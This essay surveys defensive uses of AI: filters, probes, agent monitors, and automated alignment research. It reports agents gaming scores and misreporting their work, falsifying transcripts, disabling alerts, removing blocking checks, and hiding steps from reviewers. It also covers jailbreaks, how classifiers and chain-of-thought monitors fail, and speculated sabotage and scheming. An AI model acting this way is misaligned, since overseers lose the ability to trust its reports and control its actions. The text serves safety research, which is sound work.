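Automatic updates shorten the wait for phones and browsers, but they don't suit a factory or hospital that has to test each change in case it stops a machine. The number of patches makes this testing harder. Hackaday puts Microsoft's November release at nearly 1,100 fixes, compared with a monthly average of around 100 a year earlier. An administrator who can't test them all has to guess which flaws attackers will exploit. Limited AI could help by sorting patches according to the risk to a particular network and testing them on a copy of it.

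### Proofs that rule out whole kinds of flaw

Searching for flaws never ends, because failing to find another doesn't show that none remain. In formal verification, someone instead specifies exactly what a program must never do, such as read memory outside its own space, and then writes a mathematical proof that it never does. A separate checking program, small enough for people to examine, accepts the proof only if every step is valid.

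The proof can come from an AI that nobody trusts, since the checker will reject an invalid proof. This makes writing proofs one of the safest jobs for a very capable system. Like the theorem-proving AI in Yudkowsky's example, such a system wouldn't be pivotal, but its proofs could leave attackers with fewer useful targets.

Until recently, such proofs took too much expert labour for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of one small operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are ready-made components that programmers use to build larger programs (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). In some cases, Claude first had to patch bugs that made a property false.

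Proofs are useful to a defender with a short head start mainly because they still hold when attackers get a better model. Even a much more intelligent model can't find a memory error in code that has none. But a proof covers only the specific claim being proved. For example, the proofs for a library used with RISC-V chips show that single-threaded test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They don't cover larger inputs or multiple threads. Programmers also need a new proof whenever they change the relevant code.

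Stenberg counts 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in curl so far in 2026 and estimates that a memory-safe programming language, which prevents most memory errors, would have avoided 14 of them. A proof of memory safety might have prevented about as many. To rule out the other 67, somebody would first have to specify exactly what curl should do in each situation, which is often the hard part. Proofs about software also don't stop attackers from tricking people, for example by calling an employee and persuading them to reveal a password.

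### Weaknesses in cryptography

Sometimes the flaw is in the mathematics that programs rely on, and patching one program won't fix it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) doesn't name the algorithms or describe the methods. The companies told the US government first. They say the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

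Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move to the newer standards faster. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own moves forward to the first half of 2027.

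Installation is by far the slowest step. Two computers can communicate securely only if both support the new encryption method, and old equipment may never support it. If two leading AI companies need until 2027, a small bank or a water company will probably need longer. Even after the switch is complete, somebody who recorded encrypted messages years ago may be able to read them once the old method fails.

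Defenders do have the large advantage that a replacement already exists, because cryptographers began preparing for quantum computers long before anyone had one that could break the old methods. This is differential development as Bostrom described it, though the work may protect against AI before it protects against quantum computers. If the companies had found these weaknesses before a replacement existed, they would have had to keep them secret while cryptographers designed and tested one, which normally takes years.

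How long the secret will last is uncertain. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). In their statement, the companies don't mention a pause, but they say they have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. The announcement supports her argument, because two companies had already made such discoveries independently and a third might not disclose its own.

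## AI systems that filter and watch other AI systems

The most widely deployed protective use of AI is filtering and monitoring other AI systems, as the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 do. Leading AI companies use smaller AI systems to check what people ask a powerful model and what it answers. They also use AI to watch agents for unwanted behaviour.

### How a misuse classifier works

A classifier is a program that sorts things into categories, such as harmful and harmless requests. Developers also train the main model to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on nearly every question about a subject. It is especially dangerous because making something like a chemical weapon takes many steps, and a person without expertise needs reliable answers about nearly all of them.

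Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic trains its filters:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what is allowed. The one for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry but not instructions for purifying restricted chemicals.
2. A language model without the usual training to refuse requests writes example questions and answers for each category.
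3. Software translates and rewords the examples, and a language model adds imitations of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise a subject in many forms.
4. Developers train a language model on these examples, together with ordinary harmless conversations, to tell harmful from harmless.

If a new danger appears, staff can add a rule and generate new examples instead of waiting for real misuse to learn from.

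In the 2025 system, one classifier checks each request before the main model answers. A second classifier checks the answer as the model writes it, estimating after every token (a word or part of a word) how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software cuts the answer off.

These classifiers are about as limited as a useful AI system can be. They produce only a score, which can at most stop an answer. Their job is also much narrower than that of Scientist AI, which would have to estimate the danger of almost any action.

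### Tests of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of the system, and about 183 actively participated. It offered them up to $15,000 for getting answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and together they spent more than 3,000 hours trying. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

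The most successful attacker still got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. Sharma and colleagues use this 60% rate to illustrate why an attacker who gets only some of the answers may fail to build a weapon. If a weapon takes ten steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or 0.6%. For twenty steps, it is about 0.004%. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which would be false for a universal jailbreak because the same jailbreak would work for every step.

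The early version was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic then built a cheaper and less sensitive version to block information about chemical weapons. In an automated test, the model blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts with this version and 14% without classifiers. The new version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals increased more for questions about chemistry, so the change was most likely to affect students and chemists.

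The best results for security and for convenience therefore come from different versions of the filter. People spent thousands of hours attacking the version that refused nearly half of all traffic, while the practical version was tested only against a prepared set of attacks. Anthropic has since acknowledged that a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses, turned up one universal jailbreak.

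### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced two main changes. The new classifier considers the request and the answer together, because an answer can look harmless on its own. A check that uses much less compute screens every exchange first, so the classifier examines only the suspicious ones.

The cheap check is a linear probe, which uses numbers that the main model has already calculated while producing its answer. If *a* is the list of these numbers, called activations, the probe's estimate of the chance of harm is

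σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

where *w* and *b* are weights learned in training and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. In other words, the probe just adds up the activations, giving some more weight than others. For one open model, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

The probe averages its scores over several tokens so that one odd word doesn't set off an alarm. If the average is high enough, the software sends the exchange to the separate classifier and combines both scores. The combination works well partly because the probe and the classifier tend to make fewer of the same mistakes than two ordinary classifiers do.

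Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted a weakness as serious if it produced answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| Design | Computing cost compared with the older design | Serious weaknesses found | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate checks of request and answer | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
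| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last design ran on real traffic for a month starting in December 2025, without affecting what users received. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05%. Anthropic estimates that this setup adds about 1% to the cost of running a model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) covers similar work at Google and traces the idea of a first check that takes little compute to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images.

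The saving in computation is much better established than the gain in security. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have revealed about 3.7 serious weaknesses, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time, even if every attempt were an equally good test. The test also provides little evidence about the most skilled attackers. Nobody in the bug bounty found a universal jailbreak for the design with two classifiers, but experts working outside the bounty found one using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

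### When nearly every alarm is false

As with the search for hidden data centres, even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in a million is harmful, and a filter detects 99% of harmful requests but flags 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million requests, it will almost always flag the harmful one, along with about 1,000 harmless ones.

More generally, if a share *b* of requests is harmful, the filter detects a share *d* of those, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then the chance that a flagged request is harmful is

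*db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

In the example, about 0.1% of the filter's alarms are real. Catching every harmful request would hardly change that share. Cutting the false alarm rate a hundredfold, to 0.001%, would still leave about ten harmless requests flagged for each harmful one. At the original false alarm rate, about half of the alarms would be real if one request in a thousand were harmful.

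Whether this matters depends on what the company does with a flagged request. If it only refuses to answer, a thousand refusals in a million may be acceptable, but closing each user's account or calling the police would be indefensible. Having people check the flags is slow. A service with 100 million requests a day would have 100,000 flags to check to find about 99 harmful requests. At two minutes each, that would take more than 400 people working eight-hour days.

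A second AI check is a cheaper way to sort flagged requests. In Anthropic's month of testing, the second stage cleared about 99% of the requests the probe had flagged. But a system that refuses 0.05% of requests still refuses 500 in a million, and if only one of those is harmful, the other 499 are wrongly refused.

A company can learn more from repeated flags than from a single one. An attacker who has a 1% chance of getting past the filter on each try has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. Closing an account after several flags would stop most such attackers early. It would also catch some innocent people, because a chemist whose ordinary work triggers one false alarm is likely to trigger more.

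### Models without filters

A filter protects only the systems whose owners install it, so it doesn't help with open-weight models, which anyone can run without one. A law could require filters on commercial services, but it wouldn't physically stop a person from running an unfiltered model on their own computer, and small companies might struggle to comply. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, raised a similar objection to Anthropic's proposals for mandatory risk assessments and audits, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. He said that large companies can absorb such fixed costs but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. This objection is weaker for filters that use probes, which are cheap to run, but somebody still has to build and test them.

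Defenders can also put a filter at a later step that an attacker can't easily avoid. Someone who used AI to design a dangerous protein would usually still need DNA to make it. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for sequences linked to known dangerous proteins. This check works the same way whether the customer used a filtered model, an unfiltered one or no AI at all.

New AI tools for designing proteins exposed a gap in that screening. In a 2023 trial with four DNA companies, virtually all the potentially harmful test sequences passed (The Tech, 2025). *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian et al., Science, 2025) describes the improved software that followed, which caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial (GlobalSpec).

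That is a large improvement, although the two trials may not be exactly comparable. The sequences were also computer predictions, so nobody knows how many of the proteins would be harmful. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre, an expert identifies the harder problem of predicting dangerous proteins that nobody has made yet. A list of known dangers is of limited help with those.

Screening has a gap similar to the ownership problem, because it doesn't stop orders to a company that doesn't screen. The United States adopted a national policy on screening in November 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. A national policy could close that gap in the United States, but foreign suppliers would still need their own rules.

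### Watching agents for accidents

Preventing accidents requires a different kind of monitor, one that checks what an agent does while carrying out a request, because the request itself may be harmless. The monitor can examine the agent's actions, such as the commands it runs and the files it changes. It can also examine the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act, which may reveal a bad plan before any harm is done.

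The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why monitors need to be running. According to OpenAI's report on the incident, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the chain-of-thought monitor OpenAI now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke in, but it wasn't running at the time. That is plausible, though it is easier to say in hindsight what a monitor would have caught.

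A chain of thought is also not always a faithful record, so some of the evidence a monitor depends on may be wrong. METR investigators found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, and the investigators couldn't rule out better falsifications that they had missed.

Agents can interfere with monitoring without any hostile purpose. In October, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had disabled security alerts after misunderstanding a user's routine instruction. It would be safer to keep such alerts out of the agent's control, so that they stay on even if it misunderstands an instruction.

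OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents that try to provoke other models into misbehaving, changing the task after each attempt. Auditors can look for failures too rare to appear in ordinary use, or too dangerous to wait for. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. Developers can turn each discovery into a permanent test. OpenAI cautions that monitors may miss misbehaviour, and that findings from its own researchers' work may not apply elsewhere.

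There are few public figures for how much monitors catch. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to a summary of its findings in URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), monitors caught more than 80% of cases in artificial scenarios. If a monitor has an independent 80% chance of catching each of ten suspicious steps in a plan, it would miss all ten about one time in ten million, but it would miss a single irreversible act one time in five.

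A monitor that only raises an alarm is best suited to harm that people can undo. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes monitoring that reviews an agent's work afterwards from measures that block actions in advance. Reviewing afterwards leaves time for a more careful check. Blocking can prevent irreversible harm, but every false alarm interrupts work, so the monitor has to be much more accurate.

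### Monitors of internal activity

In a December 2026 post, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, wrote that it expects current monitoring to become less effective because models may do more of their reasoning internally, without showing it in their chain of thought. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

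Researchers at the company Goodfire have also trained probes to detect reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies the cheating and that the probes can detect it as it happens. A probe like this can run all the time with little computation, but it detects only what its developers trained it to detect, so it may miss unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

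Translating a model's internal activity into text could reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to do this with two copies of a model. One copy turns activations into a written description, and the other tries to recreate the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate recreations, so the description has to contain information about the activations.

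When Anthropic used this method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions indicated that the model had sometimes recognised a test without saying so. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods, which was necessary because the training rewards a description for helping to recreate the activations and doesn't directly reward it for being true.

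Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind on models in use. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough as a primary line of defence. For now, they are most useful for finding where to investigate, since a false description would then waste some time but wouldn't determine the conclusion.

### Why the risk was low in 2026

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* argued that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment in the company's models was low. It said the company's safeguards were likely to prevent harm from known misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent harm from severe misalignment that nobody had noticed and that affected a model's behaviour generally. The argument therefore relied heavily on a separate claim that this kind of unnoticed misalignment was very unlikely to exist.

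METR examined the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

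The review was fairly brief and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has acknowledged its models may understand how researchers test and monitor them better than the researchers believe. If so, a model's good record under monitoring would be weaker evidence of how it behaves when nobody is checking.

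If METR is right, Anthropic can't count on its models' limited capability to limit the risk for long, because its research is making them more capable. Each more capable model will need better monitoring or better alignment to keep the risk from rising.

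## Using AI to do alignment research

In automated alignment research, AI systems do research on making later AI systems safe. Many people consider this the most important protective use of AI, because safety methods may not keep up with more capable models without AI's help.

### Why human researchers may be too slow

AI already speeds up the research that makes AI more capable. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark's newsletter, describes AI as able to automate a major part of AI development and speed up everyone who works on it. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

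Suppose alignment researchers need a year to make each new generation of AI safe, and a new generation arrives every year. If capability research becomes twice as fast and alignment research doesn't, developers will have six new generations after three years but know how to make only three of them safe.

In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this situation "a recipe for disaster" unless the problem turns out to need little work or people greatly slow AI development. He proposes aiming first for an AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence could do that research too. People who can't build an aligned superintelligence by themselves might still build the AI researcher, which could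 then help them build the superintelligence.

The argument shows only that the AI researcher is the easier target, not that it is easy enough. Carlsmith quotes critics who object that people need aligned AI before they can safely rely on its help. He hopes that AI will become very useful for safety before it can overpower humanity.

### From OpenAI's 2023 plan to 2026

OpenAI made this idea an official goal in 2023. Its "superalignment" team planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast computing power to scale up its work, as Carlsmith recounts in *AI for AI safety* (2025). OpenAI dissolved the team the following year, but interest in the idea continued.

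By 2026, companies said AI was taking part in their research. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. Post-training is the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves, so it includes much of the practical work of alignment. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of such work, but that AI could not yet design its own successor without human help.

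Both companies were describing their own products, and outsiders were more cautious. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and did not believe the model would enable fully automated AI research.

### Which steps AI can do

A research project usually goes through a cycle of ideas, experiments, interpretation and criticism. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on all four steps. For each of two unpublished papers, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the paper's central question, six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission.

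One question, which is relevant to alignment, was about the "personas" that language models take on and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect that new data differ from the data a model was built for. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, giving the first paper a score of 2 out of 6 and the second a 1.

| Step | What the agents did well | Where they failed |
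|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Reviewed the literature and proposed hypotheses close to the experts' own | Gave up their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests |
| Experiments | Wrote the code, repaired faulty systems and ran hundreds of experiments | Stopped with more than half of the money for AI models unspent |
| Interpretation | Dropped attractive claims that the data didn't support | Drew broad conclusions from a few failed attempts |
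| Criticism | Found many of the faults that the experts later found | Added caveats instead of redesigning the study |

The agent studying personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few ways of using a model's internal activity to detect changed data. When none worked, it concluded that no such method had an advantage, a conclusion that Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called "a huge leap". An AI reviewer rejected every draft, yet neither agent fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours.

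Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own answers, which they had spent months on. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures. Newer models might do better, though probably not well enough to work unsupervised. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither model did Epoch AI's own work tasks to the standard it sets for an employee.

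### Agents that improve a safety score

AI does much better when somebody has already turned the research question into a score. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes an "Automated Alignment Researcher", nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. This task was a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than they are. Each copy worked in its own isolated environment and shared its findings on a forum.

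Researchers in this area often measure success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The student is the strong model trained on the weak teacher's answers, and the ceiling is the strong model's score when trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 81% and the ceiling is 90%, the method has recovered 70% of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. Kirgis and colleagues note that the agents reportedly did better than humans in a limited comparison.

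In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known problems in small open models, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests. For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, wrote up a method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and received a score from a separate program.

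A method's score on each test was the share of the possible improvement it achieved, so raising a model from 60% to 80% scored 0.5. The program combined the scores for each problem with a geometric mean, which is lower when progress is uneven. Scores of 0.8 and 0.2 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.4, and if any score is zero, the combined score is zero. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

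For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while a researcher cost $150. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

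The comparison favours the agents, because they could learn from each result while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and the noise in their scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would typically be about 8 points too high. The experiment therefore shows that AI can search through many possible fixes quickly and cheaply, but not that it has better research ideas than people.

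In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had received only part of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of around 2,400 training examples that raised the model's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Automated alignment research needs weaker AIs to help align stronger ones, as Sonnet 5 did here. But Sonnet 5 chose the examples by their results on the same kind of audit, so the gap between the two versions may be larger in ordinary use.

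If such small sets of examples prove reliable, they would also reduce the extra work that careless developers are tempted to skip.

### When a score is not enough

Having a score doesn't guarantee that agents will find anything new. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models had to invent a training technique as good as a recently published human one, which lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the human technique, and each received 3,000 hours of chip time.

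GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, or 35% if we ignore how much its method slowed down training. That gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also made their work look better than it was. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good result, and their own reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups also understated how much they relied on existing methods.

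Two newer models probably had the human paper in their training data. GPT-6 Astra partly reproduced the published technique and got the best score of any model, but didn't credit the source. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce it and gave up. Neither matched the original, so implementing a good idea can be a bottleneck too.

This test involved capability research, so the same weaknesses should slow capability research too. Carlsmith finds this somewhat reassuring, because AI companies have strong commercial reasons to fix those weaknesses. But capability research can often make progress by raising a score, which AI does well. Kirgis and colleagues say nobody knows how much capability research depends on open-ended work. If alignment research depends on it more, AI will speed up capability research first.

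### Telling good safety research from bad

Carlsmith's main worry about AI systems that aren't trying to cause harm is evaluation failure. An AI may be able to do excellent safety research, but people won't get it if they can't tell good research from bad. The AI might cheat on the measure of success, tell its supervisors what they want to hear, or produce something nobody knows how to judge.

Mathematics largely avoids this problem because a computer can check a formal proof no matter who wrote it. No comparable check can show that a model won't deceive people once it can get away with it. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the model's behaviour in tests, and judge how strong that evidence is.

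Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about alignment research that experiments can test, because people have a good record of judging experimental science. He is more worried about what he calls conceptual research, such as working out how a future system might escape control or whether a whole safety strategy is sound. People can judge such research only by thinking and arguing about it, and experts often keep disagreeing, as in philosophy.

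*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that even AI systems with no hidden aims could lead a company to release a dangerous model. Training rewards AI for work that human judges approve, so the mistakes that remain tend to be those the judges miss. Some may be mistakes that no human would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested.

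Combining many test results is also difficult because the tests may share a false assumption. Suppose a safe model always passes a certain kind of test, while a model that is secretly scheming passes half the time. If the chance of scheming is 50% to begin with, ten independent passes reduce it to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that all ten tests share a false assumption that lets any schemer pass. The same ten passes then reduce the chance of scheming only to about 9%, and a thousand more tests of the same kind would hardly reduce it further. AI researchers built from the same model are especially likely to share such assumptions.

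The evidence from 2026 supports a milder form of this objection for experimental work. The experts in the study by Kirgis and colleagues were confident in their rejections, but they had spent months on the same questions. Epoch AI's staff had to check each submission carefully to find the inflated results. If every AI paper needs that much human attention, people's time will still limit the pace of safety research.

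Cheating can make even a simple measurement almost useless. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that the model could complete tasks of about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

AI reviewers aren't yet a reliable substitute for experts. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), an AI reviewer gave papers written by the agent Claude Code an average score of 5.45, about the same as human submissions to a leading conference. However, it gave accepted human papers an average of 5.59 and rejected ones 5.34, so its scores barely distinguished the two groups. Human review is noisy too. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees assess the same papers, they disagreed on roughly a quarter of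 them.

### Sabotage and pleasing the grader

Carlsmith's other central objection is differential sabotage. An AI that wants power might do safety research badly on purpose while doing capability research well, because good safety research could stop it. It might hide a flaw in an experiment or hold back its best ideas.

None of the experiments above found this. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted the same method in case it scored higher by chance. In others, agents built training data that imitated the tests, or they hid a forbidden step from the program reviewing their plans. This looks like an effort to score well rather than to undermine safety. It is also weak evidence about sabotage, because a monitor can count only the cheating it detects, and Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid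 detection.

A model that wants to please its grader could do similar damage without being hostile. Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions did what the grader wanted more often, which suggests that this kind of training can teach a model to care about its score.

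The run left out safety training, so the result may not apply to released models. But an AI researcher with this tendency would do honest work where graders can detect cheating and unreliable work where they can't. Safety research would suffer more than capability research because it is often harder to judge. The AI would not be trying to undermine safety research, so looking for hostile intentions would not reveal the problem.

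### Replies to the two objections

Carlsmith proposes first automating alignment research whose results people can test, then using those results to better judge research they can't test. AI systems could run many experiments on detecting deception, interpreting a model's internal activity, and measuring how well people judge difficult work with AI assistance. That could make it safer to rely on AI for conceptual research later. The success of Chen and colleagues suggests that the first step can begin, but their work does not yet extend to the harder task of judging research that people can't test.

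AI might help by breaking a large question into parts that people can judge separately, or two AI systems might debate it. Bowkis and colleagues object that some parts will still require difficult judgements, and that existing methods can't combine uncertain answers that depend on each other. They suggest having AI condense a large body of research into a few new, especially informative studies, which people could check properly.

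Sabotage is less of a concern if the AI isn't inclined to attempt it. Carlsmith thinks the first AI able to do expert research may not be a schemer, particularly if it arrives soon and resembles current models. Developers could also use systems without long-term goals, like Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, for part of the work. If they suspect a system of scheming, they should use it only for research whose results they can check thoroughly, and only until they have a more trustworthy one. Carlsmith regards this as dangerous and would prefer to slow development.

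In their experiment, Chen and colleagues limited the agents' access and autonomy. The agents couldn't see the hidden test data or change the scoring, and another program had to approve their code before they could train anything. However, they still needed broad knowledge. Carlsmith acknowledges that alignment research may require AI to think about human psychology and computer security, which would also help an AI trying to escape control. An automated alignment researcher is therefore a less limited system than a misuse filter or a program that recognises data centres.

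### Data, computing power and time

Alignment is a young field, so there are few examples of excellent research to train an AI on and few experts to grade its work. AI also tends to be best at tasks that companies have worked hard to prepare it for. Without a deliberate effort, it may become good at more profitable work before it becomes good at alignment research.

A company can use the same chips to test a safety method, train a more capable model or serve paying customers, so the computing power available for safety research depends on the company's priorities as well as how many chips it has. Carlsmith fears that companies will give safety too small a share, even if AI could use more for this research.

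Experiments also take time. Five agents could try about 150 methods in two days because each trial took less than two hours. Chen and colleagues expect that some harder problems will appear only after an agent has been working for days. If each trial took five days, five agents would need 150 days to run the same number. More agents and chips would shorten this, unless each experiment depends on the result of the last. Even an AI researcher that thinks much faster than a person would have to wait five days to find out whether a model misbehaves on the fifth day.

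## Timing, and what each takeoff speed requires

Some safety work can't be hurried, so the benefit of protective AI depends on how much time passes between AI becoming very useful for safety and becoming too dangerous to use. This interval is central to Carlsmith's 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*. The title refers to any strategy that relies heavily on AI labour to deal with misalignment, without waiting for people to make radical progress on alignment by themselves.

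### Two competing feedback loops

Carlsmith groups the things AI could improve under three "security factors". Safety progress is the ability to develop more capable AI safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to measure and forecast how dangerous a further step in AI development would be. Capability restraint is the ability to slow or stop development when safety requires it. In his simplified picture, a developer can handle AI safely up to some level of capability. Safety progress raises that level, restraint keeps the developer's systems below it, and people use risk evaluation to judge how close the systems are to it.

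AI could help with all three. For safety progress, it could help with alignment research and make software more secure. For risk evaluation, it could run safety tests and make forecasts. Carlsmith finds forecasting especially promising because events show whether a forecast was right, so developers can train and grade a system on the results. For restraint, AI could help governments negotiate and inspect each other's projects. It could also help armed forces shut projects down, which he considers one of the scariest uses.

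Two feedback loops then compete. In the capability loop, AI helps build more capable AI. In the safety loop, people use safe AI to improve the security factors, which lets them safely use more capable AI to improve the factors further. Carlsmith wants the safety loop to outpace the capability loop or hold it back. But while capability stands still, safety researchers don't get better AI to work with.

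### The sweet spot and how it could fail

Carlsmith's "sweet spot" is the range of capability in which AI can greatly improve the security factors but can't yet overpower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. Better precautions raise the upper limit. For example, if networks were more secure, people could safely use an AI that would be able to break out through today's networks. AI can help improve precautions, so using the sweet spot well can extend it.

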